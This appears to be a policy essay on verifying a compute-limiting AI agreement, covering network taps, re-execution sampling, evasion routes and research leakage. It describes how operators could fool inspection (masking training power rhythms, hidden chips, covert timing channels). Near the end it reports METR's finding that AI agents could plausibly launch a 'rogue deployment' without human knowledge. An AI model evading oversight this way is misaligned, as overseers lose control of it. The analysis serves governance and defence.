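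| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | These signals show how much computing the chips do | Sensors and analysis methods still need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Enough people know of a violation, and at least one is willing to talk | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees tell inspectors | Accomplices cannot all lie convincingly | Usable with little preparation |
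| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacked computers | Spies can get past the other side's security services | Already in use, with uncertain results |

The chip itself offers the most detailed view. With secure boot, a chip starts only with approved system software, which could then log everything the chip runs. Confidential Computing runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result. The Future of Life Institute has described a working proof of concept that uses a security component called a Trusted Platform Module to certify the inputs and outputs of a fine-tuning run (a short round of extra training on an existing model).

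Checking is difficult because the chip under suspicion also produces the evidence. Its owner can open, probe and attack it for years. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version of the Trusted Platform Module, which had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues.

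Commercial services may adopt weaker versions sooner. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates hardware certificates for running models as a near-term option, meaning that companies could provide them if a regulator gave them two to three years, but found that the model services on Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not yet offer them. In its description of a design for confidential inference, Anthropic acknowledges that the features needed to share encrypted memory between an ordinary processor and an AI chip are not yet well established.

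Taps and sensors are separate devices, so they don't rely on the chip's own security. Inspectors could design them for security instead of speed and attach them to existing chips. But they are less precise, because they have to infer what a chip is doing from outside.

Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, so its power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a facility where this rhythm is a little under one cycle per second, while ordinary inference has no such rhythm. If the power supply suppresses a narrow band of frequencies around that rhythm, the sign of training disappears and the rest of the signal looks normal. These results come from a model, and the owner of a real data centre could also reorder the calculations to change the pattern.

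The last three layers rely on people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, excluding the workers who built and maintained the data centres. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94%. For a team of 20, it would be about 18%. A government can therefore weaken all three layers by using a small, carefully vetted team, which will become easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

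### How shared weaknesses undo the benefit of several layers

If the layers fail independently, evading all of them is much harder than evading any one. If each of the six has a 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that all six miss it is 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

Now suppose there is also a probability *c* that one shared weakness disables every layer at once. If *pᵢ* is the chance that layer *i* catches the violation when it works, the chance of a miss is

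$$P_{\text{miss}} = c + (1 - c) \times \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

With *c* at 20%, the chance of a miss rises from 5% to about 24%. More layers with the same weakness could not reduce that chance below 20%, so inspectors would gain more by removing the weakness.

A weakness can do serious damage without affecting all six layers. Taps and sensors may both send their data to the same trusted computers for analysis, and anyone who compromises those computers could make both useless. A supplier might sell flawed parts for several kinds of device. A small, loyal team defeats both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and leaves spies with few people to recruit.

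The layers sometimes work better together than they would if their failures were independent. To defeat a chip's security features, a government might need people to find a flaw, tamper with machines or swap a design at the factory, and any of them could reveal the effort. Baker and colleagues therefore expect the layers that rely on people to protect the technical ones too.

### One check from start to finish

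*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya, describes how taps and re-execution could work together. Cankaya invites engineers to find mistakes in the draft.

The system depends on hashes, which are short strings calculated from data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same hash. An operator can therefore commit to the data by handing over its hash, without revealing the data.

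Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in a declared data centre:

1. The question arrives over an optical fibre. A tap on the fibre copies all the traffic, including the model's answer on its way out, and calculates hashes. The tap does not know where one question ends and the next begins.
2. The hashes leave over another fibre, which splits so that the inspectors and the operator receive the same signal. The operator recalculates the hashes to make sure that the inspectors' tap is not sending out anything else.
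3. The operator stores the original traffic and writes a manifest, a list stating which hashes belong to which question and answer.
4. Later, perhaps after several months, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random.
5. The operator puts the matching traffic into an isolated computer room on its own site, along with the details needed to repeat the work, such as the model and its settings.
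6. Each side has its own trusted computers in the room. These recalculate the hashes, feed the question to the declared model and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
7. The computers also check whether the model is on the approved list, whether anyone used it for a forbidden purpose, and whether the work was really training.
8. If both sides' computers reach the same verdict, a short result leaves the room. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes they checked.

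The inspectors choose their sample only after the operator has committed to the records, so the operator can't limit false records to the questions that won't be checked.

If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the new answer differs from the old one, the operator may have lied about the model, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the two sides' computers disagree with each other, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins.

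Comparing the answers is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits would add 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right and get 1,000, since it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,010. AI chips perform a huge number of such additions, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. These small differences can eventually change a word in the answer.

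Inspectors could accept answers that are nearly the same, but a cheat could then hide messages or extra work in the permitted differences. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that common software for running models can reproduce its results exactly if the operator records the right conditions and the software avoids certain operations. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the rounding of several kinds of Nvidia chip without using those chips. These were software experiments, and a frontier company's private software could cause further problems.

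Inspectors might also re-run only part of the calculation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a method in which the operator records the intermediate numbers passed between blocks of a model's layers. A checker then picks a block and recalculates it in a secure area of a chip. This takes less work than repeating the whole calculation, but inspectors must again trust the chip's security features.

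### How many records inspectors need to re-run

Re-running every record would require roughly a second data centre, so inspectors would have to take a sample. If they check a random fraction *f* of all records and *k* records are false, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P_{\text{catch}} = 1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If inspectors re-run one record in a thousand and a cheat has falsified 3,000 of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. With only 100 false records, it would be about 10%. Sampling therefore works best against large violations, such as a secret training run in a declared data centre, which would have to disguise a very large amount of work.

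The formula assumes that a false record always fails when inspectors re-run it. If half of the 3,000 false records passed, the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 78%. The formula also assumes that all work leaves a record. A chip that communicates through an untapped cable leaves no record to sample, so inspectors also need to check the wiring and compare the declared work with the total computing the chips could have done.

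Sampling also works best against a government that wants to stay in the agreement. Such a government loses if inspectors catch it even once, and cheating makes no sense when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. Sampling is a weaker deterrent for a government about to leave the agreement, because it has much less to lose.

False alarms would weaken this deterrent. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of pieces of work a day, even with sparse sampling. If they re-ran five million a day and faulty hardware made one in a million fail, they would get five false alarms daily. A cheat could blame a real violation on the same faults, while inspectors who treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors first and agree on how to investigate a mismatch. Inspectors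 would need that procedure almost as much as the equipment, but the paper leaves the political part of it open.

### What network taps would cost

The cost depends on which traffic the inspectors want to record. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, April 2026) estimates the following costs as a share of the data centre's cost.

| Where the taps go | What they can show | How much they record | Estimated cost |
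|---|---|---|---|
| At the boundary | Questions, answers, files and commands going in or out | Everything | Less than 0.01% |
| Between chips and storage | Which models and data the chips load, and when they save a model | Probably everything, as hashes | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Between groups of chips | Numbers that chips exchange during training or while running a large model | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |

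Taps at the boundary are cheap because text takes up little space. In Cankaya's example, a group of 256 chips worth about $10 million produces 385,000 tokens (words and word fragments) a second. With about 250 bytes of packaging for each token, the output is 96 megabytes a second, which an inexpensive network card can handle. Even if a data centre with 200,000 chips had a hundred times as much traffic as the example implies, the parts for its taps would cost about $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's first Colossus data centre.

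Stock exchanges already use similar devices. The German exchange has installed dozens to record trading traffic with precise timestamps, because regulators need complete records from traders who may want to hide something. But the exchange does not have to protect its records from a hostile government that owns the building. Cankaya was still calling for a working prototype in an AI data centre, and proposed starting with a small data centre that runs models but does not train them.

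Inside the data centre, the traffic is much heavier and delays do more harm. Optical fibres are fairly easy to tap, since a piece of glass can divert some of the light. But many of the fastest connections are short copper cables within a rack, and tapping those would require help from manufacturers and at least a year of preparation. If taps were placed only between groups of chips, a frontier training run could take place inside one group without any data crossing a tap, since some groups of Google's custom chips contain more than 9,000 chips.

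Boundary taps would not detect that run either, although they might record its results as they leave. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) states this limitation of its own design, which records hashes of everything that enters or leaves. Cankaya thinks boundary taps could be enough if they captured everything, since an operator has to send instructions in and get the results out. The main uncertainty is how much information could leave unnoticed, for example in the timing of messages. Cankaya's rough estimate is 100 bits a second with defences in place, but nobody has confirmed it with measurements at a real data centre.

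### How inspectors could tell ordinary use from training

Inspectors could impose limits that ordinary use can meet and a large training run can't, so that they needn't understand everything a data centre does. Answering a customer takes a fixed model, the customer's question and a modest amount of computing, whereas a newly trained model depends on an enormous amount of data and on every earlier step of the training. For example, a trillion tokens of training data would be a million times longer than a very long request of a million tokens.

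*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test based on this difference. It defines "compartmentalized" work as work with a property that inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have. An operator would prove, without revealing confidential information, that all its work is compartmentalized. The paper argues that no data centre could pass while carrying out a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to fool the test.

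A simpler approach is to restrict the connections. In Cankaya's example, each server of eight chips sends out about 3 megabytes of text traffic a second. If inspectors set the limit at 10 megabytes a second, customers would notice no difference, but sending an update to a model with one trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours. Ordinary training exchanges updates far more often than that.

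Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes such limits for small groups of chips. The design would also send each customer's request to a randomly chosen group, so that an owner could not easily split a training run across groups. Inspectors would not have to read the traffic or re-run any work. Because Lucid Computing is describing its own design, independent engineers would need to try to defeat it before governments relied on it.

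The main objection concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of this work is inference. A developer might use 95% of its compute, all under inspection, to produce and score the attempts, and use the other 5% covertly. At that ratio, a hidden project with 500,000 chips could use 9.5 million declared ones. Limits on communication might then do little to slow the project.

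Such a project would still have to send the attempts out and bring updated weights in. If declared chips may run only approved models, inspectors could expose the updated weights by re-running a sample. They could also look for customers whose requests resemble training exercises, although many honest customers also use AI for programming and mathematics. The objection is strongest against rules that only limit communication, and weaker against a system that also checks which model is running.

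Plan A would combine several methods. It would remove the fastest links between racks, limit the remaining ones, regularly wipe the chips' memory and re-run samples of the recorded work. Several engineering questions remain open:

- How much would slow connections delay training? Developers can compress updates and send them less often, but there is little evidence on how well this works with thousands of servers.
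- How could the limits allow for video? Video needs far more capacity than text, and an owner could use the extra capacity to move weights.
- How can inspectors wipe a rack's memory quickly and prove that nothing remains? Existing methods are slow and may miss some of the storage.
- How can inspectors recognise training from a program's code? An owner could disguise it, and future training methods may look quite different.
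- How much could the inspectors' own equipment leak? A strict limit on outgoing data would protect a model's weights but not its methods.
- How much would exact re-execution slow down a frontier company's normal work?

### Which checks can stay confidential

Most of these methods do not require developers to publish their research, or even show it to foreign inspectors. Usually only a hash, a signed certificate or a short verdict leaves the site.

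| Check | What the other government receives | How far testing has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary taps | Hashes of the traffic | Similar devices work in financial exchanges; no pilot in an AI data centre by April 2026 |
| Re-running a sample | A verdict on the chosen records | Software experiments on several kinds of Nvidia chip |
| Confidential Computing | A signed certificate or test result | Commercial products, and a pilot evaluation of an AI model |
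| Compartmentalization | Proof that the work stays within limits | A published protocol |

The pilot evaluation involved the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. It shows that a developer and an evaluator can run a test without giving each other all their secrets. But these organisations were cooperating, and the pilot did not test whether the equipment could withstand a government trying to cheat.

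Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might eventually replace the isolated computer room. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes proofs that a company answered a request with the model it promised, while keeping the weights, the model's design and any hidden instructions secret. Such a proof shows that the company has a valid record of the calculation, but not which chip did the work or what else the company's chips were doing, so inspectors would still need to rule out undeclared work.

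Analysts have generally thought that zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation for frontier training, but Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) dispute this in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Inspectors could reduce the computation by selecting training steps at random and requiring the operator to prove only those.

Confidential checks could also protect customers' privacy. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests that hardware could require every request to pass through an approved safety process, so that nobody would need to collect and read people's conversations. This would require secure hardware, and it would give the people who approve the process considerable power over what everyone can ask.

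If these tools work, governments will not need publication to find out whether declared data centres follow the rules. They may still want it for other reasons, such as letting outsiders search the training logs for problems nobody thought to test for. A confidential check can show that a company kept its training run below a limit, but not that the limit was low enough. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a problem that verification does not solve.

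Governments would also have to decide how much to publish about the inspection equipment. If the designs are open, outside experts can look for flaws and both sides have more reason to trust the devices, but a cheater can also study the designs and practise on copies. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods for experts to examine and keeping others secret, so that a cheater who has learned to defeat every published check cannot be sure of passing.

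## What a hidden project could achieve with published research

Checks inside declared data centres do not cover chips that inspectors never found. The danger from those chips depends partly on their number, and even more on how fast published methods improve.

### How big the project might be

In the Plan A scenario, the hidden project has 0.25% of the world's compute in early 2029, or about 500,000 of 200 million H100-equivalents. AI companies use roughly half of the world's compute for monitored research, about 200 times what the project has. That research compute is split among several rival companies, so the project is less far behind any one of them. A member of the AI Futures Project wrote in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that a hidden project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal, which implies that each of them had about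 15 million H100-equivalents.

The scenario's figure is lower than the group's central estimate. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, a competent Chinese effort could divert roughly 0.5% of the world's compute, or 1 million H100-equivalents out of 200 million. The group's 80% interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4%, assuming China starts a year before the deal and the United States enforces the rules competently.

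If the count missed 1.5% of chips, 3 million would go uncounted, six times as many as the scenario assumes. A 3% gap, like the one from smuggling, would leave 6 million uncounted. One project is unlikely to own all of them, but 3 million is near the top of the group's interval, so that number is worth planning for.

### How much of the research would reach it

The AI Futures Project guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to a hidden project under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The figure for total transparency is below 100% because the group counts better training data as algorithmic progress, and much of that data would stay secret. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* assumes that the algorithms themselves would leak completely in that case, so the 67% is mostly a guess about what share of progress comes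 from ideas and code rather than data.

The group calls these estimates very rough. It admits that its members are not security experts and has invited security experts to make their own forecasts.

The co-author also estimated how much of all progress would leak, counting bigger training runs as well as better methods. A hidden project can't copy a bigger training run, but it can steal the resulting model. The co-author assumed that 10% of model weights would leak under total research transparency, 1% under filtered transparency and 0.1% under algorithmic security, and that half of all progress would come from methods and data. Under total research transparency, the estimate is therefore half of 67% plus half of 10%, or about 38%. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a world in which 80% of progress comes from bigger training runs, which is closer to the goal of Plan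 A.

| Rule | Methods and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total leaked, half of progress from compute | Total leaked, 80% from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 10% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 3% |

(The post labels the figures for methods and data as the share *defended*, but its totals only work if they are the share leaked.)

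Getting most progress from compute nearly halves the leakage under total research transparency, to 21 percentage points. Stolen weights become more important, since they account for 8 of those points. A plan that publishes its methods and relies mostly on compute for progress has to guard its finished models extremely well.

### Which advances are easy to copy

Architectures and optimisers (the rules by which training adjusts a model's weights) are easy to copy, because a competent outsider can rebuild them from a few pages of description and test them on a small model.

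Large training environments are much harder to copy, because each task needs software for the model to work in and a way of scoring the result. A hidden project could learn what to build from a paper that describes thousands of such tasks, but it would still have to build them. Sending out a 10-terabyte collection would take up a campus's entire outgoing connection for 116 days under Plan A's limit of about one megabyte per second. Software written for one kind of chip is also less useful to a project that has gathered a mixture of old and smuggled chips.

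Other methods are easy to copy but work best at a scale the hidden project can't reach. Suppose a method is no better than its predecessor for a training run of size *C₀*, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. For a run of size *C*, the gain is

$$G = 2^{\log_{10}(C / C_0)}$$

A company whose runs are 1,000 times the break-even size becomes 8 times as efficient. A hidden project that has read the whole paper but has a thirtieth of the company's compute becomes only about 2.9 times as efficient. That is about half of the company's progress, since two gains of 2.9 times multiply to roughly 8.

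Nobody in the debate over Plan A has established how common such methods are. One forum participant guessed that 90% of progress depends on scale. If that share of the published progress behaved like the example, leakage under total research transparency would fall from 67% to an effective 37%.

There are two reasons not to rely on this discount. First, researchers can find a method that helps at large scale without working at that scale, as the transformer's inventors did with no more compute than earlier researchers had. Second, a hidden project would lose only part of the benefit, and only for a time. As its other methods improved, it could train larger models and gain more from the papers it had already read.

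### A worked timeline

Forecasters often combine chips and algorithms into a single quantity called effective compute. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) describes how Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines converted expected improvements in algorithms into equivalent increases in training compute.

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100 times the effective compute that the 500,000-chip project has on the agreement's first day, or the equivalent of 50 million H100s running that day's methods. Suppose also that the monitored projects make their methods three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI's draft treaty cites for recent progress. The hidden project neither gains nor loses chips, and it develops no new methods of its own.

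Let *H* be the hidden project's chips, *D* the danger level, *a* the factor by which monitored methods improve each year, and *L* the leakage. After *T* years, the project's effective compute is *H* × *a*^(*L* × *T*). Setting this equal to *D* and solving for *T* gives

$$T = \frac{\ln(D / H)}{L \times \ln a}$$

At 67% leakage, the project needs 4.61 ÷ (0.67 × 1.10) years, or about 6.3. The table keeps the danger level at 50 million and varies the number of hidden chips.

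| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | Years at 67% leakage | Years at 47% | Years at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 6.3 | 8.9 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5.3 | 7.6 | 25 |
| 3,000,000 | 1.5% | 3.8 | 5.4 | 18 |
| 6,000,000 | 3% | 2.9 | 4.1 | 14 |

When research is published (67% leakage), doubling a hidden project's chips saves it only about a year, because the published methods would make its existing chips twice as effective in about that time. Doubling them saves 4.5 years if research is secret (14% leakage). An accurate chip count therefore delays the project more when research is secret. With published research, inspectors could find five-sixths of the chips in a 3-million-chip project and delay it by only about two and a half years.

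The factor of 100 is invented, but it roughly fits the Plan A scenario, in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. In that scenario, a leading company has 30 times the hidden project's compute in 2029. If the company's methods then became three times as efficient in a year, it would have 90 times the effective compute the project started with.

In the scenario, the deal stops the companies about a year short of superintelligence, yet the hidden project seems to need until about 2043 just to match top human experts. One reader was puzzled that a year's work would take it more than ten years, especially if it can read almost all the new research. The AI Futures Project answered that compute drives much of the progress, and the hidden project has very little. The illustration also helps explain the delay, because the hidden project's methods have to improve enough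 to make up for the other company's chips.

### What happens if the monitored projects slow down

The rate of three times a year describes companies that are racing. Plan A's consortium would try to hold the rate down. These are the times for a project with 500,000 chips:

| Yearly improvement in monitored methods | Years at 67% leakage | Years at 47% | Years at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | 8.9 | 30 |
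| 2 times | 9.9 | 14 | 47 |
| 1.5 times | 17 | 24 | 81 |
| 1.2 times | 38 | 54 | 180 |

If the monitored projects keep tripling their efficiency each year, moving from total research transparency to filtered transparency delays the hidden project by less than three years. Continuing to publish but slowing the improvement to 1.5 times a year delays it by almost eleven years. The hidden project's timeline is 30 years both under total research transparency with methods that improve by about 26% a year and under algorithmic security with methods that triple in efficiency each year.

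The AI Futures Project's reassurance about hidden projects seems to depend on such a slowdown. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's calculation that even with 1.5% of the world's compute, a cheat would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. In the illustration, a project that size needs only 3.8 years if published methods improve threefold each year, and more than ten only if they improve by no more than about 1.5 times a year. The group's own model is more detailed, so the numbers needn't match, but any such estimate depends on an assumption about how well regulators can restrain research.

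Even if publication weakens companies' incentive to look for better algorithms, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* predicts that many researchers will keep looking because they enjoy the work. Companies could also still profit from improving the whole industry's products.

### Relaxing the other assumptions

A hidden project would probably have some ideas of its own. It could also add chips through smuggling, or lose them as they wear out. If its own research improves its methods by a factor *b* each year and its stock of chips changes by a factor *c*, the formula becomes

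$$T = \frac{\ln(D / H)}{L \times \ln a + \ln b + \ln c}$$

The table returns to 500,000 chips and monitored methods that triple each year.

| Change to the illustration | Years at 67% leakage | Years at 47% | Years at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 8.9 | 30 |
| The project's own ideas add 20% a year | 5.0 | 6.6 | 14 |
| A fifth of its working chips fail each year | 9.0 | 16 | Never |
| Both | 6.6 | 9.7 | 41 |
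| The danger level is 10,000 times its starting compute | 13 | 18 | 60 |

Even modest research of its own would halve the time a hidden project needs if other developers keep their algorithms secret, but would save it little more than a year if they publish them. Secrecy is therefore less valuable against a government with excellent scientists than against a group that can only copy others' work.

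The project's own ideas could matter even more if the consortium succeeds in slowing everyone else. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that Plan A would deliberately leave some algorithmic improvements undiscovered while the world built far more chips, so a breakthrough would have a bigger effect when it came. Another reader asked what would stop a secret project from developing the methods everyone else had agreed to avoid. Nothing in the published research would stop it, and the project might even learn where to look from the debates about which methods to ban. If monitored methods improve by only 1.2 times a year, then at 67% leakage the project needs 38 years with no ideas of its own, but 15 years if its own research adds 20% a year.

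Chip failures, by contrast, slow the project. If a fifth of the working chips fail each year, as in the earlier dismantling example, and only 14% of progress leaks, the project loses compute faster than its methods improve and never reaches the danger level. If 67% leaks, failures delay it by less than three years. A government that can smuggle in replacements would lose less compute.

The danger level is the assumption with the least evidence. An older model published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, used a much larger gap. Its best guess was 10,000 times more effective compute than AI that can just perform 20% of tasks. That would roughly double all the durations in the illustration. But the model's median prediction was that the largest training run would cross the gap in only three years, because investment would rise and AI would automate more of the research. A hidden project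 couldn't match the investment, but it could use its own AI systems as researchers, which would make the last part of its progress faster than a formula with constant rates suggests.

The formula may also be wrong to assume that, at 14% leakage, the other 86% of progress stays secret for as long as the agreement lasts. If every method instead leaked after three years, the project would need about 7.2 years, which is the 4.2 years it would take with full leakage plus the three-year delay. The advantage of algorithmic security over total research transparency would then fall from 24 years to one. The AI Futures Project has asked for forecasts of how long methods would take to leak. Such forecasts would be more useful than a more exact leakage percentage.

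### Falling behind while becoming more dangerous

A hidden project can fall further behind the monitored projects every year and still get closer to a dangerous system. Suppose the monitored projects increase their research chips tenfold over ten years, while their methods improve by 1.5 times a year. Their effective compute grows by a factor of about 577. With 67% leakage and no new chips, the hidden project's effective compute grows by a factor of 15.

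The monitored projects started with 200 times the hidden project's compute and now have about 7,600 times its effective compute. But the hidden project has gone from a factor of 100 below the danger level to less than a factor of seven below it.

Whether the first number or the second matters more depends on the threat. A government that wants to dominate its rivals has to overtake them, or at least come close. If everybody else has far better AI and far more of it, a secret system that would have been decisive in 2029 may be of little military use ten years later. The secret project would also be able to run far fewer copies of its model. If each copy needs about 30 chips, 500,000 chips can run about 17,000 copies, while 100 million can run more than 3 million.

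Other threats don't require the hidden project to be ahead. A system that can help design a pandemic pathogen is dangerous even if better systems exist, and so is one that its developers can't control. More capable monitored systems could help with defence, for example by developing vaccines, but the pathogen would still exist.

The monitored projects' lead over a hidden project may not keep growing. The hidden project would ignore Plan A's long pause at the level of top human experts, so it would gain on them during that time, although it would have fewer new methods to copy.

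The AI Futures Project's probabilities refer to different outcomes. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member gave a hidden project about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a risk of around 20% that a hidden project overtakes the deal or gets close enough to force the other countries to act. Both figures account for the chance of discovery.

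A government might also cheat without expecting to win. According to the scenario, a hidden project isn't worth attempting because its chance of victory is below 10%. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China might gain from signing the deal and cheating even if the project failed.

The project could also serve as insurance against the deal's collapse. Once both sides had destroyed their new data centres, they would fall back on reserves of compute agreed in advance. A government's 3 million hidden chips would have been negligible just before the destruction, but if each reserve held 10 million H100-equivalents, they would now give it 30% more compute than its rival.

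### Could a new method need very little compute?

The timeline assumes steady progress, but one discovery could suddenly shorten it. A published method that made training ten times as efficient would save the hidden project about three years at 67% leakage. A hundredfold improvement published on the agreement's first day would bring the project to the danger level immediately.

To argue that this is possible, one commenter estimated that running a human brain takes about a quadrillion operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. By that estimate, 500,000 H100s would have the raw processing power of at least 500,000 brains. Estimates for the brain are very uncertain, and a project could match its speed without knowing how it learns. But if the estimate is anywhere near right, a hidden project is limited more by its methods than by its number of chips.

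The participant in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* who considered such leaps rare was answering a question about a rush to build a brainlike system. The participant pointed out that people have long thought about brainlike designs without success, which suggests that they are hard to build. The participant also saw no reason why Plan A would greatly increase the effort going into such a discovery, though advances in neuroscience might make the discovery easier.

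However, even a small yearly chance of a large improvement adds up over a long agreement. If there were a 2% chance each year of a hundredfold improvement, the chance of at least one would be about 18% over ten years and 45% over thirty. The 2% is invented, but past discoveries can't rule it out. The expert-level AI systems that Plan A would use for alignment research could also come across ideas that make AI more efficient.

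Better hardware could have a similar effect. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog expected unconventional processors, which use physical processes to do arithmetic, to gain ground between 2030 and 2035. The reader thought they could be at least a million times as efficient and might run today's leading models on about 20 watts. The reader was extrapolating from laboratory examples, and a device that runs a model efficiently may be unsuitable for training one. Still, if many small factories made such devices, governments could no longer track new compute by watching a few large ones.

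### What publication adds to open-weight models

A hidden project can start from one of the many models whose weights developers have released, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can train them further. The weights carry the results of training on large datasets and in training environments, so they give the project some of what it could not copy from a paper. If monitored projects publish a better way to improve a finished model, the hidden project can apply it to one of these released models.

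The saved computing may not matter much to a large project. Under the MIRI team's assumptions about chip speed, 500,000 H100s could repeat the training of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 in less than two hours, although no real cluster would run that efficiently. The project would gain more from the data behind the model and from running thousands of copies as research assistants. A member of the AI Futures Project argued that a hidden project would struggle to use the legally deployed expert-level systems for AI research, because operators would monitor customers' requests. The project could avoid this problem by using an open-weight model on a hidden machine, where nobody can monitor it.

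Starting from an existing model could save small groups a lot of time. Sixteen H100s would need about six years to train DeepSeek-V3 from scratch. If a new technique could make an existing model dangerous with 10²³ operations of extra training, the same 16 chips could apply it in 73 days, and a university with 1,000 chips could apply it in just over a day. Either cluster would be hard to notice in a count of the world's 200 million chips, and the 16-chip cluster would fall below the registration threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

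The commenter who wanted legal limits on AI publications thought that models already in wide use probably wouldn't contribute to a loss of human control, however people combined or configured them. But retraining a model with a technique discovered after its release could give it abilities that its developer never tested for. An old model's size and original training probably limit what it can learn this way, but nobody can say in advance where that limit is.

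Plan A would keep the weights of new frontier models secret, so the best public models would gradually fall behind them. Governments could also exempt techniques for improving finished models from total research transparency and let inspectors study them first. Like filtered transparency, this exemption would protect against small groups better than against the states that supply the inspectors. It would also withhold some of the research outsiders most need to see, because developers use the same kind of training to make their models safer.

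## Whether publication improves oversight and weakens the race

Publishing frontier research would help a hidden project get closer to building a dangerous system, so supporters of publication have to show that it has benefits more limited disclosure can't provide. They say it would improve regulation, make cheating in declared data centres riskier, give companies less reason to race, and make it much harder to train secret loyalties into AI systems. Filtered transparency would also provide some of these benefits.

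### What one evaluator was allowed to ask

In the first half of 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, an assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to some unpublished information, such as how the companies used those models.

The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR researcher, describes how evaluators questioned four AI companies. The evaluators had to work out what they wanted to argue about risk before they saw the evidence, then write questions to fit, each with an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI. They could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said that theirs did not. They could not ask a company to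 describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have pointed to a problem nobody at METR had thought of. A friend of the researcher's compared this to auditing a building's security by asking about unlocked doors instead of getting the blueprints.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. The companies could also redact anything they had shared, and for months only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the material. When the group could talk to other specialists, many new considerations came up. In METR's first exercise inside a company, the one employee involved hid its progress from his manager for three weeks.

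Most of these obstacles arose because the companies controlled access. Inspectors under filtered transparency would work at the site with a right to read the code and follow up anything odd, so they would not need a questionnaire. Thomas Larsen said on Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* that companies can press evaluators to write more favourable reports because they now let them in voluntarily. A law guaranteeing access would remove much of that pressure without requiring companies to publish anything. But the inspectors still could not discuss their findings with the people who might understand them best, and that restriction is much harder to lift without publication.

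It is unclear from the researcher's account how much the restrictions harmed the result, or whether the late considerations changed METR's conclusions. Those conclusions were alarming anyway, since METR found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. METR was also only one organisation, and it relied on the companies' cooperation, so its experience cannot show how a regulator with legal powers would have done, or whether thousands of public readers would have found anything it missed.

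Limited access can also lead a company to correct its public statements. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report on the danger from AI systems that automate research. METR later updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report accordingly. METR published both versions of its review and explained the differences.

### A conclusion without its evidence

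METR had much deeper access later in the year. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's understanding of what might slow this progress changed several times during the study, so a fixed list of questions sent in August would probably have missed some of what METR learned.

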